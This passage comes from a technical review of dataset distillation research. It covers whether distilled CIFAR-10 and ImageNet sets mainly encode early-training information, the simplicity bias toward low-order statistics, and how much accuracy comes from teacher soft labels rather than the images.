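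They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 distilled to 10 images per class, or 100 in all. They compared distribution matching, gradient matching, trajectory matching and a 2022 version of back-propagating through training. For back-propagation, they started the optimisation from real photographs, because images that started as random pixels came out almost grey and worked poorly for training other kinds of network. They trained a three-layer convolutional network for 300 steps, which on the full dataset is about one and a half epochs, or passes through the training set. Networks often train on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, so "early" here means within the first 1% of such a run.

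### Agreement with briefly trained networks

A network trained on 100 distilled images is much less accurate than one trained on the full dataset, so distillation must lose information. Yang and colleagues considered two explanations. A distilled set might hold what a network learns from all the data when its learning is cut short, or what it learns from only a small part of the data.

To decide between them, they compared each distilled-data model's test-set predictions with those of two groups of controls. For the first, they trained 520 networks for 100 epochs each on random subsets of 0.5% to 5% of the real images. For each distillation method, they kept the 20 to 30 networks whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the distilled-data model's. For the second, they trained networks on the whole dataset and stopped when accuracy came closest to the distilled-data model's, which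 was at step 35 for gradient matching, 40 for distribution matching, 90 for trajectory matching and 130 for back-propagation.

With all four methods, the model trained on distilled data agreed with the early-stopped networks on considerably more test images than it did with the subset-trained networks. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with two newer distillation methods. The pattern also held for distribution and trajectory matching on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images. The other two of the original four methods failed to produce usable images for that dataset.

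Networks trained in the same way also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether this variation could explain the gap. They measured how often each control network agreed with the others in its group, then calculated how unusual the distilled-data model's agreement would be for a member of that group. It would be very unusual among the networks trained on subsets and much less unusual among those stopped early.

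Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, can also limit learning, as early stopping does. Yang and colleagues trained 300 networks on the full data with strong weight decay, but the distilled-data models still agreed more with the early-stopped networks than with these.

However, the early-stopped networks had not finished one epoch. An epoch took about 200 steps, so they had seen roughly 9,000 to 32,000 different images once each, while the subset-trained networks had seen 250 to 2,500 images 100 times each. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a distilled set does not act like a small sample seen many times, but it cannot separate the effect of stopping early from that of seeing many different images. Yang and colleagues chose the stopping points to match accuracy, so these points are not evidence that gradient matching stores information from earlier in training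 than back-propagation does.

### When networks learn to recognise distilled images

Yang and colleagues also trained a network on real images and tested it after every step on the distilled ones. By about step 150, its accuracy on the distilled images had stopped improving, though its accuracy on real test images was still rising. By then it correctly classified all the images distilled by back-propagation and trajectory matching, while its accuracy on those distilled by distribution and gradient matching fluctuated between about 70% and 80%. Yang and colleagues inferred that whatever the network learned after step 150 was irrelevant to the distilled images.

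For two of the methods, accuracy stopped rising because it had reached 100%, so the plateau is weak evidence about later learning. The result for distribution and gradient matching is more informative, since accuracy stopped rising below 100%. Even so, the experiment shows only that networks learn to classify distilled images early, as they would any easy images. A hundred very typical photographs would probably produce a similar curve.

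### Curvature of the loss

A network can classify an image correctly and still have something to learn from it. To look for this, Yang and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. The full description of the curvature is the Hessian matrix $H$, which contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, summarises the total curvature. The matrix is too large to compute in full, so they estimated the trace from random vectors $v$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$:

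$$\operatorname{tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}_v\big[v^{\top}Hv\big]$$

Yang and colleagues trained a network on real images and measured the curvature of its loss on the distilled ones. For images distilled by back-propagation or trajectory matching, the loss curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others during the first 50 steps, as it usually does near a random starting point. Between steps 50 and 150, the curvature rose above that for real training images, which they interpreted as the network rapidly learning what the distilled images contain. The curvature then fell almost to zero. The gradient hardly changes in a flat region, and they took the flatness to mean that the network had little left to learn from these images.

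Training the network for 300 more steps on only images distilled by back-propagation or trajectory matching improved its accuracy by less than 2%.

The curvature peaked at around step 50 with one distilled image per class. With 50 images per class, it peaked after step 100 and fell more slowly, so larger distilled sets seem to hold information that networks learn somewhat later.

Yang and colleagues drew no such conclusion for images made with distribution matching and gradient matching, because the curvature for those images fluctuated too much. Training on them beyond 300 steps still changed the network, but it lowered accuracy on real images by 5% to 7%.

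The flat curvature partly follows from the recognition result. With the usual classification loss, if a network assigns probability $p$ to the correct class, the curvature with respect to that class's score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the network is 50% confident and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Once a network recognises all 100 images with high confidence, the loss on them must be nearly flat. The extra training is stronger evidence because it directly measures whether the images can still improve the network.

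### How distilled images differ from real ones

Distilled images cannot be used like ordinary images, because their pixel values can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that real images have once scaled. When Yang and colleagues forced the values back into this range for images made by back-propagation, the accuracy of networks trained on them fell from 58% to 44%, so a good part of the images' usefulness depended on the out-of-range values.

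They also added up to 250 real images per class to sets of 10 distilled images per class. Adding between 2 and 50 lowered accuracy for some methods, and larger additions brought little benefit. The same additions raised accuracy substantially when they started with 10 real images per class instead. Networks trained on distilled images thus make predictions similar to those of early-stopped networks, but the distilled images do not behave like real data in training. *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation* (2026) treats this fragility as a general problem, in which a set that works for one training recipe may fail with a different optimiser or different random changes to the images.

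Training on distilled images also affected how confident networks were. With distribution matching, the network's predictions on real test images changed little after step 50, but its test loss kept rising because it grew more confident in its answers, more than half of which were wrong. An early-stopped network may therefore give many of the same answers as a distilled-data model, but with different confidence.

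### What a single distilled image contributes

To find out what each image contributes, Yang and colleagues used the leave-one-out comparison described earlier. With only 100 distilled images, they could retrain the network without each one in turn and needed no approximation. The influence of a distilled image $x_d$ on a real test image $x_t$ is the amount by which the loss on $x_t$ rises when the network trains without $x_d$. The usual classification loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are these probabilities after training with and without $x_d$, the influence is

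$$I_{x_d\to x_t}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a network trained on all 100 images gives a photograph of a yellow car an 80% probability of being a car, and removing one distilled image lowers this to 40%. The influence is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An influence of zero means that removing the image did not change the probability.

Yang and colleagues checked that these influence values were more than noise. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, the new values correlated strongly with the original ones. The correlation was still moderately high when they combined each distilled image with 100 real images instead of the other 99 distilled ones, so an image's effect does not depend entirely on the rest of the distilled set. Influence was only weakly related to how similar two images looked to a trained network, so a search for similar photographs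 would not have given the same results.

CIFAR-10 labels each image only with its class, so the researchers asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to describe the object and the background in each test image. They then read the descriptions of the most strongly influenced images and listed the attributes that kept recurring.

To test whether a distilled image was linked to an attribute such as "yellow", they ranked the test images of cars by the distilled image's influence on them and checked whether yellow cars came near the top. They used precision, the share of images down to a given rank that showed yellow cars, and recall, the share of all yellow cars that appeared by that rank. Yellow cars ranked notably high for two distilled images made by back-propagation and one made by trajectory matching.

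Other images made by back-propagation influenced different kinds of photographs. One car image mostly influenced photographs of cars in parking lots and garages. One plane image influenced photographs of planes parked on the ground or on a runway, while another influenced those of jets in the sky. One bird image was associated with blue sky, another with grass and trees, and a frog image with muddy, rocky or dark backgrounds. Some images influenced more than one kind of photograph. For example, a plane image made by trajectory matching influenced photographs of both airliners over the ocean and red biplanes.

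These links are suggestive, but Yang and colleagues' method makes them look stronger than they are. LLaVA may have described some of the small, blurry images wrongly. The researchers also chose the attributes by reading descriptions of images that already had high influence scores, then used the same scores to show that the attributes mattered. With many distilled images and many possible attributes, some pairs will match well by chance. A fairer test would fix the list of attributes in advance or check the links on new photographs.

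The links might also come from the real photographs that the researchers used to start back-propagation. If an image began as a photograph of a yellow car, its influence on yellow cars might come mostly from what was left of the photograph, not from the optimisation. The comparison between methods is also weak evidence, because networks trained on images from back-propagation were more accurate in general than those trained on images from distribution matching, as well as better at recognising yellow cars.

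Most of the attributes in the influence results are colours or backgrounds, such as blue sky, grass, snow or dark mud. Networks plausibly use such cues early in training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour with probes even from an untrained network. The influence results therefore fit the early-training account better than examples such as yellow cars and parked planes suggest, though these may seem too specific to be learned in the first epoch.

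### Do the methods only look at early training?

Distilled images might hold information learned early in training because the distillation algorithms use little else. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Data Distillation Can Be Like Vodka* (2024) that trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 uses only the first 15 epochs of a 200-epoch training run. IDC, an improved form of gradient matching, uses the first four. Matching longer stretches of training takes a lot of computation and tends to produce worse images.

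This explains part of the finding, but probably not all of it. Fifteen epochs are ten times as long as the 300 steps that Yang and colleagues studied, yet networks still learned little from the trajectory-matching images after those 300 steps. The images seem to contain less information than their targets did. Back-propagation showed the same pattern, even though it minimises the loss on real data after training on the synthetic images and does not match a window of real training. However, memory limits keep its simulated training short, which may also favour whatever a network can learn quickly.

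Kinoshita and colleagues show mathematically how early information can enter a synthetic example. In the simplest case they study, the correct answer depends on only one direction $\beta$ in the input, so that $f^*(x)=\sigma^*(\beta^{\top}x)$ for some function $\sigma^*$. The average matrix of second derivatives of $f^*$ is then

$$A=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big]=c\,\beta\beta^{\top},\qquad c=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\sigma^*)''(\beta^{\top}x)\big]$$

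They prove that one step of gradient matching turns a random starting example $\tilde x$ into approximately a multiple of

$$A\tilde x=c\,(\beta^{\top}\tilde x)\,\beta$$

This vector lies along $\beta$ wherever $\tilde x$ started, so the optimiser has removed nearly everything except that direction. This holds only if $c \neq 0$. For some functions the average curvature cancels out, and one step would then not recover the direction.

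In an experiment with ten-dimensional inputs, a network learned the task when one synthetic example replaced the real data in the first phase of training, but not when a random real example did. The same synthetic example also helped a network learn other functions of the same direction, including one with $c=0$, from which one step of gradient matching could not have extracted the direction. The information kept from the first phase was therefore useful for more than the original task.

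They distil the second phase of training separately, and the resulting data stores information about the network's final layer, largely in the labels. They think this information is specific to the network's architecture, and that their result confirms earlier findings that distillation encodes the beginning of training. But they chose to divide training into phases, and the first phase was a single training step. The proof explains how early information gets into synthetic data, but doesn't show that a method with access to all of training would encode more early information than late.

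### Distilling later training

If distilled images lack what networks learn late, distilling later stages should improve them. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* tested this by taking targets from either the first or the second half of a 40-epoch training run. Early targets worked better for small sets and late ones for large sets. In the images, early targets changed the colours drastically, blurred fine details and blended objects into their backgrounds, while late targets added texture to the animals and detail to plain backgrounds.

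With 1,000 images per class, a fifth of CIFAR-10, a method that chose the stretch of training to suit the size of the distilled set reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full dataset. Ordinary gradient matching reached 76.6% at the same size, which was worse than the 78.4% for randomly chosen real images. At this size, leaving out unusual examples lowers accuracy more than making typical ones clearer raises it.

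The method's learned soft labels and its use of real photographs as starting images also contributed to the 85.5%. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, choosing the training stage raised accuracy from 48.5% to 50.8%, soft labels alone raised it to 53.0%, and the two together raised it to 55.0%. Matching late training changes the starting photographs only slightly, so the set of 10,000 distilled images keeps much of the original detail. The result therefore does not show that distillation can compress everything a network learns late in training into new images.

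*Sequential Subset Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2023) divides the synthetic images into groups and optimises one group at a time. It evaluates each new group together with the finished ones but changes only the new images, so they tend to hold different information from the earlier groups. The first group was enough to capture what networks learn in the early epochs.

Chen and colleagues distil each set of images for a different part of training. They distil one set, train a network on it, and then distil the next set starting from that network's weights. A new network later trains on the first set, then on the first two together, and so on. For CIFAR-10, they made five sets, each with 10 images per class. They compared three ways of using these sets with each other and with the same number of images distilled in one stage.

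| How the network uses 50 images per class | Trajectory matching | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled in one stage | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| Five sets, all at once | 65.9% | 76.2% |
| Five sets, one after another | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Five sets, adding one at a time | 74.2% | 76.5% |

Adding one set at a time gained 2.3 points for trajectory matching and 2.0 for IDC over single-stage distillation. Later training therefore offers something that single-stage distillation misses, although the gain is modest and the full dataset gives 88.1% in the same comparison. For IDC, the order made almost no difference as long as the network kept all the images, so most of the benefit came from the content of the later sets. Order mattered much more for trajectory matching, partly because each set has its own learned learning rate and no single rate suits all five.

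Another of their experiments gives some of the clearest evidence for the early-training account. They counted how often each real image went from correctly to incorrectly classified during training, and treated images with low counts as easy. For the first stage, they distilled only images with counts below three, which made up 36.5% of the training set. Networks trained on the result reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% when they distilled the whole training set. The harder 63.5% of the images therefore added nothing measurable to a distilled set of this size. This result agrees with what Xu and colleagues found for much smaller sets, and it does not depend on comparing predictions or measuring curvature.

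Newer methods that use image generators also favor easy images. In *Difficulty-guided Sampling*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the mix of easy and hard images from one such method differed from that of the original dataset. They generated a large pool of images and selected a subset that followed the original mix more closely, which improved accuracy across several datasets and networks.

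Chan-Santiago and Shah (2026), in *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation*, measured how much generated images repeat one another. They took 50 generated images per class for ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and split them into five groups, each with 10 images per class. A network trained on one group classified the images in another with an average accuracy of 94.7% for a standard generator and 87.1% for a method that steers the generator towards useful training images. They concluded that the groups largely duplicate one another, but high accuracy could also mean that the images are easy to classify, as over 80% of the standard generator's images were. These generators do not imitate early training, so a preference for typical examples can also arise in other ways.

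Their remedy is to generate images in stages and favour those with a high score on

$$S(x)=\ell(x;\theta_{\text{now}})-\tfrac12\,\ell(x;\theta_{\text{full}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{now}}$ are the weights of a network trained on the images generated so far and $\theta_{\text{full}}$ those of a full-data model. A high score means that the current network finds the image difficult but the full-data model does not. Without the second term, the generator produced more images that the full-data model misclassified, and some of these no longer resembled their class. With it, average accuracy from one group to another fell to 57.7%. On ImageNette, with 50 images per class, a ResNet-18 trained on the new images reached 85.0% accuracy, against 81.5% for the best earlier method. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the two methods were level, at 60.1% and 60.2%.

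## Does simple structure survive before fine detail?

Distilled images seem to hold mostly what a network learns early in training. According to a hypothesis called the distributional simplicity bias, networks first use simple statistics of the training data, such as the average brightness of each pixel, and only later use more intricate ones. If so, small distilled sets would hold mainly simple statistics. Good evidence supports this order of learning, at least on small images. The evidence that distilled sets follow it is weaker, and one study of distilled images suggests otherwise.

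### Moments of a two-pixel image

A moment is an average of a product of pixel values. Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either black (0) or white (1). The first-order moments are the means, $\mathbb{E}[x_1]$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_2]$. The second-order moment $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]$ is the average of the two values multiplied together, and the covariance subtracts what the means alone would predict:

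$$\operatorname{cov}(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]-\mathbb{E}[x_1]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]$$

Suppose the two pixels always match in class A and always differ in class B, and each pixel is white in half the images of each class. The means are then identical, so a network that used only the means could not tell the classes apart. But the covariance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac14$ in class A, where both pixels are white in half the images, and $-\tfrac14$ in class B, where they are never both white.

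With three pixels, even the covariances can fail to distinguish two classes. Let class A contain the images with an even number of white pixels and class B those with an odd number, with every image equally common. In both classes, every pixel has mean ½ and every pair of pixels has covariance 0. The classes differ only in the third-order moment $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2x_3]$, which is 0 for class A and ¼ for class B.

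The number of moments grows quickly with their order. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which gives about 4.7 million second-order moments and 4.8 billion third-order ones. A small dataset cannot reproduce all of these. Ten images can have exactly the same mean as a class of 5,000, but they vary in at most nine directions, so their covariance can only crudely approximate the original, and a single image has no covariance.

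### Training on copies that match some statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, started with a single artificial neuron that had to separate two classes of points. Two coordinates of each point came from one of two rectangles, depending on its class, and the rest were random noise. The neuron could only draw a straight boundary between the classes. Early in training, its weights $w$ pointed along the difference between the class means, $\mu_+-\mu_-$. They then turned towards

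$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. This formula gives less weight to directions in which the points of each class vary a lot. Later still, fourth-order statistics moved the boundary towards the one that separates the rectangles perfectly. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the neuron had not learned a more complex kind of function. It had come to use more of the statistics of its data.

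The size of the dataset had a similar effect. When trained on only a few points, the neuron performed equally well whether they came from the rectangles or from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same means and covariances. With more points, the rectangles gave better results. This suggests that small datasets mainly carry low-order statistics, but the experiment used one neuron and randomly drawn points, whereas a distillation algorithm optimises its examples.

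To study deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built artificial copies of CIFAR-10. The simplest useful copy drew its images from one Gaussian distribution per class, with the same mean and covariance as the real images and no other structure. Image generators produced two other, more realistic copies. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each copy and on the real images, starting from the same initial weights each time, and tested it on real images throughout.

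| Copy of CIFAR-10 | What it preserves | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from ten adversarial generators, one per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The order was the same for several other designs, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was also the same for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it does not depend on starting from random weights.

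The evidence is clearest for means and covariances. It is mathematically impossible to build a copy with chosen third-order statistics and no higher-order ones, so the two generated copies differ from real images in many ways. Networks trained on these two copies also performed similarly for longer than one would expect if all the third-order statistics mattered. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order structure affects learning at that stage.

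Fifty steps is about an eighth of an epoch, but Yang and colleagues concluded that distilled images hold what a network learns in about one and a half epochs. The two papers used different networks and training settings, so their steps are not exactly comparable. Even so, what a network learns "early in training", as Yang and colleagues use the phrase, probably includes more than means and covariances.

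### Testing networks on altered statistics

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones at many points during training. If a network relies on low-order statistics, giving images of one class the low-order statistics of another should change its answers, while removing the higher-order statistics should make little difference.

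To change the statistics of class $P$ into those of class $Q$, they applied the smallest average change to the pixels that gives the images the right mean $\mu_Q$ and covariance $\Sigma_Q$:

$$T(x)=A(x-\mu_P)+\mu_Q,\qquad A=\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$$

For a single pixel, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the formula recentres the values and rescales them. This is a conflict test because the edited image has the mean and covariance of one class but much of the visible content of another.

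On CIFAR-10, a network unaffected by the edit would classify much less than 10% of the edited images as the new class. All the networks exceeded that rate, and one design, ConvNeXt, classified over 40% of the images as the new class after about 1,000 steps. The effect then weakened with further training. Networks therefore rely on low-order statistics early in training, but even at the peak, more than half of the edited images were not classified as the new class.

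To remove higher-order statistics, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched each class's mean, or its mean and covariance, and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on these images rose early in training and later fell, often to below chance. It peaked earlier and lower for images that matched only the mean.

There was very little decline on MNIST. Artificial digits with the same means and covariances as the real ones are clearly recognisable, while CIFAR-10 images made the same way look nothing like their classes. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that average images work about as well as distilled ones on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, so distilled CIFAR-10 images must contain more information than the class means.

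Even a method that matches only means can preserve higher-order statistics. Distribution matching compares average features, and a feature can combine several pixels. If one feature were the product $x_1x_2$, its mean would be a second-order moment of the pixels. Neither Refinetti and colleagues nor Belrose and colleagues tested networks trained on distilled images, so it is unclear which orders of statistics such networks use. Applying the edits above to those networks would test this directly.

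The same order of learning appears outside image classification. Belrose and colleagues proved that when each token (a word or part of a word) is encoded as a list of zeros and a single one, the moments of text are equivalent to the frequencies of token combinations. They then tested language models on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text fell early in training and then rose. In the larger models it later fell again, apparently because they had learned to pick up the statistics of a passage while processing it. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that language models stop improving on interactions among a few tokens while they are still learning interactions among many. *A theory of learning data statistics in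 diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar bias in image generators.

### A theory for tasks with few relevant directions

Kinoshita and colleagues worked out mathematically what distillation keeps when the task itself has a simple structure. Each input $x$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed entries, and the label depends on only $r$ directions:

$$y=\sigma^*(\beta_1^{\top}x,\dots,\beta_r^{\top}x)+\text{noise}$$

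The directions $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_r$ are perpendicular to one another, and $\sigma^*$ is a polynomial. Changing $x$ in any other direction leaves the noise-free label $f^*(x)$ the same.

The network has one hidden layer of $L$ units and is trained in two phases. The first phase is a single gradient step on the hidden layer's weights. The second phase keeps those weights fixed and trains the output weights for many steps.

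The theorem for the first phase extends the one-direction result described earlier. One step of gradient matching in effect multiplies each synthetic input by the average matrix of second derivatives, $H=\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2f^*(x)]$, which removes most of the input outside the $r$ relevant directions. About $r^2$ of these synthetic inputs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the second phase to reach a low error on new data. If $r=1$, a single input can be enough.

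Storing the distilled data takes $r^2$ inputs of $d$ numbers each, plus on the order of $L$ numbers for the output weights, which gives the bound of order $r^2d+L$ on their total size. The network has about $Ld$ weights, so the distilled data take less space than the network when $r^2$ is well below $L$.

For normally distributed inputs, a standard identity connects $H$ with moments:

$$H=\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,(xx^{\top}-I)\big]$$

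The entries of $H$ therefore measure how the label varies with products of two inputs. The theorem assumes that all $r$ directions can be recovered from $H$, so each must affect these second-order statistics. This is true if the label is $x_1x_2$. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, which resembles the three-pixel example, $H$ is zero and this step would extract nothing about the task. The theorem thus shows that distillation can preserve second-order structure very compactly, but not that it favors this structure over higher-order structure, because the assumption excludes tasks that have only higher-order structure.

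Real images and networks break several other assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the layers of a deep network usually train together over thousands of steps. The class of an image may not depend on a few fixed directions in pixel space. The main theorems also assume that the network is retrained from one fixed set of initial weights, although a smaller experiment with random initial weights worked too.

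The distillation method in the theorem reduces the amount of data one has to store but increases the amount needed to begin with. The number of real examples it requires grows as $d^4$, where $d$ is the input dimension, compared with about $d^2$ for ordinary training on the same task at a fixed error. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, $d^4$ is about 90 trillion. Practical distillation needs far fewer examples; when Kinoshita and colleagues distilled 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to 10 per class, accuracy was 43%, about the same as when all 50,000 are distilled.

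They also checked the idea on real images by comparing the main task-relevant directions in the features of real and distilled images. An overlap of 1 means the two sets of directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Distilled images in total | MNIST overlap | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 overlap | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 92% | 0.27 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% | 0.51 | 44% |
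| 500 | 0.94 | 99% | 0.66 | 54% |

Overlap and accuracy rise together, as the theory predicts. However, larger random samples of real images would probably also have greater overlap, so the table does not show how much of the effect is specific to distillation. The results do suggest that ten images hold most of the relevant directions for MNIST but only a small fraction for CIFAR-10.

### Distilled images that became more complex

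Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about small sets in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*. They used the ridge-regression method described earlier and computed the similarities between images as a network with infinitely many units in each layer would. With learned labels, ten CIFAR-10 images gave 64.7% accuracy in the regression, while the best ten-image set for training an ordinary network gave 49.9%.

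Nguyen and colleagues started from real photographs and examined whether optimisation made them simpler. The images generally gained texture and contours. A distilled apple, for instance, seemed to consist of many apples nested inside a larger one. The image set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how its images differ, also grew. The researchers estimated this number from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours.

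They then split the similarity matrix of 500 images into five bands, ordered from the directions in which the images varied most to those in which they varied least, and ran the regression with one band at a time. For real photographs, the top band alone gave most of the accuracy. For distilled images, accuracy was spread more evenly across the bands, and with one network design it came mostly from the lower ones.

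The first two findings could hold even if networks learn simple things from distilled images. Adding random noise to photographs would also raise their intrinsic dimension, and an image made of many apples may look complicated even if a network learns from it only what apples have in common. The band result is stronger evidence of complexity because it measures accuracy directly.

The difference from Yang and colleagues' results may come from the length of training. The regression formula gives the outcome of completed training, so distillation that uses it should not favour whatever a network learns quickly. If this explanation is right, distilled images are simple mainly because most methods simulate only a short stretch of training, and a small set need not be simple. Comparing short and long training with the same network and number of images would help to separate the effect of training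 length from that of set size.

### Simple and complex features in a trained network

The experiments with moments describe the data. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, looked inside a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet instead. They decomposed the activity of its second-to-last layer into 10,000 features, far more than the layer has units. They then scored each feature by how early in the network a linear probe could read it. For a feature $z$ scaled to a variance of 1, the score is

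$$K(z)=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}R_\ell^2$$

where $R_\ell^2$ is the share of the feature's variation that the probe predicts from layer $\ell$. A feature that a probe can read from every layer scores near 0, and one that becomes readable only at the end scores near 1.

Simple features included sky, grass, lines and watermarks, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. To find out when the network had learned each feature, Fel and colleagues tried to read it from the second-to-last layer at earlier points in training. More complex features tended to become readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Part of this link is unsurprising, because a colour that is easy to read from the first layers should also be easy to read from a network that has barely trained.

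Here, a feature's importance means its average contribution to the class scores. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, complex features were generally less important than simple ones, and the most important features had become readable in earlier layers. The network's preference for simple features therefore grew during training, so it cannot be only a passing stage before the network learns fine detail. But an epoch of ImageNet covers over a million images, so the measurement after the first epoch came too late to show what happened in the first few hundred steps.

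Complex features each contribute little alone but matter together, so Fel and colleagues call them "support features". When they removed features from the network, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably. A reduced dataset that taught only the individually important features would therefore produce a weaker network. The importance measure also favours common features, since it averages over images. A feature that decides the class of one image in a thousand will score low even if the network depends on it for that image.

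### When rare detail matters

Low-order statistics also carry little information about rare groups. Suppose 1% of the images in a class differ from the rest by $\delta$ on average, where $\delta$ has one entry per pixel, and otherwise vary in the same way. This group shifts the class mean by only $0.01\,\delta$ and the covariance by only $0.0099\,\delta\delta^{\top}$. It might hardly affect either statistic even if it were as easy to recognise as a yellow car among grey ones.

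This makes it hard to tell whether networks favour simple patterns or merely frequent ones. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation, because their networks favoured an easy feature over a hard one that matched the label more often. But the data do affect which patterns networks favour. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that the training text determines whether a language model favours a grammatical rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure.

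Some abilities depend on rare items in the training data. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2022 experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, developed this ability only if the training data had many rare classes and items appeared in bursts. A reduced dataset that kept every common pattern but dropped the rare classes could therefore prevent the ability from developing, even if no single rare class mattered much.

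Giving more weight to difficult examples can also help. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a method that trains a small language model for about a third of an epoch and records how its loss on each example changes. The method then repeats or rephrases the examples that were difficult for the small model before training the main model. This improves the main model's performance on new data. The result is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that a few easy images are enough for distilling one image per class. The language-model method keeps the easy examples in a large dataset, while a set with one image per class has little room for anything beyond a typical example.

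## Is the surviving information in the images, the labels or the network?

A distilled set can give good accuracy for several reasons. The images may contain the information a network needs. The labels may come from a teacher trained on the full dataset and add information the images lack. The images may also suit only the kind of network that the distillation algorithm used. Researchers test these explanations by changing only the labels, the starting images or the network. On ImageNet-1k, most of the accuracy of some well-known methods comes from the teacher's labels, and random photographs labeled by the teacher give about the same accuracy.

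### The same images with different labels

In their 2026 work on drifting, Cazenavette and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on distilled versions of ImageNet-1k with 10 images per class to compare the three kinds of labelling introduced earlier. The fixed soft labels came from a ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset, whose predictions were averaged over ten random crops of each image. The constant relabelling used four teachers of different designs.

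| Distilled images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | Teachers relabel at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 8.1% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| Drifting with MoCo-v3 features | 27.0% | 40.3% | 48.5% |

SRe2L optimises images until a trained classifier recognises them. The same SRe2L images gave five times the accuracy when teachers relabelled them. Drifting used features from MoCo-v3, a network that learned from photographs without labels, and its images were better than SRe2L's in every setting. Its lead was 19 points with hard labels but only 8 points with constant relabelling, so the results with constant relabelling alone make the two sets of images seem much more alike than they are.

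### How the teacher's knowledge gets in

A hard label picks one of 1,000 classes, which takes about ten bits. A teacher's label gives a probability for each class, so it can also indicate how much a particular husky looks like a wolf. The student in this experiment made 300 passes through 10,000 images, so it received about 3 million such labels, or 3 billion probabilities. The teachers computed all of them using weights learned from 1.3 million photographs.

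In a simple case, the student can learn everything from the labels. Suppose the teacher is linear and computes its class scores as $z=Wx$, where the input $x$ has $d$ numbers. Take $d$ linearly independent inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$, and let $Z=WX$ hold the teacher's scores for them. Then

$$W=ZX^{-1}$$

A student that fits these scores recovers the teacher exactly, even if the inputs are random noise with no information about the dataset. Judging the inputs by the student's accuracy would therefore attribute information to the noise that actually came from the teacher.

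The choice of images matters for deep networks, which are not linear. When Cazenavette and colleagues left out the random cropping they normally use during distillation, accuracy was 0.2% with hard labels and 1.9% with constant relabelling. When they optimised raw pixels instead of building each image from several resolutions, the figures were 3.3% and 24.7%. Relabelling by a teacher can therefore greatly raise the accuracy obtained from some poor images, but accuracy stays very low with others. Because the gain depends on the images, the difference between the hard-label and relabelled scores does not measure the teacher's contribution alone.

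### Random photographs as a comparison

If the teacher supplies most of the information, ordinary photographs should work about as well as distilled images. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) tested this on ImageNet-1k, using randomly chosen training photographs labelled the same way SRe2L labels its synthetic images. Each image had 300 soft labels, one per altered version of it. With ten images per class, a ResNet-18 reached 25.8% accuracy on the photographs and 21.3% on SRe2L's images. With 50 per class, it reached 54.3% on the photographs and 46.8% on SRe2L's images. SRe2L's images were better only at one image per class, with 2.9% against 1.6%.

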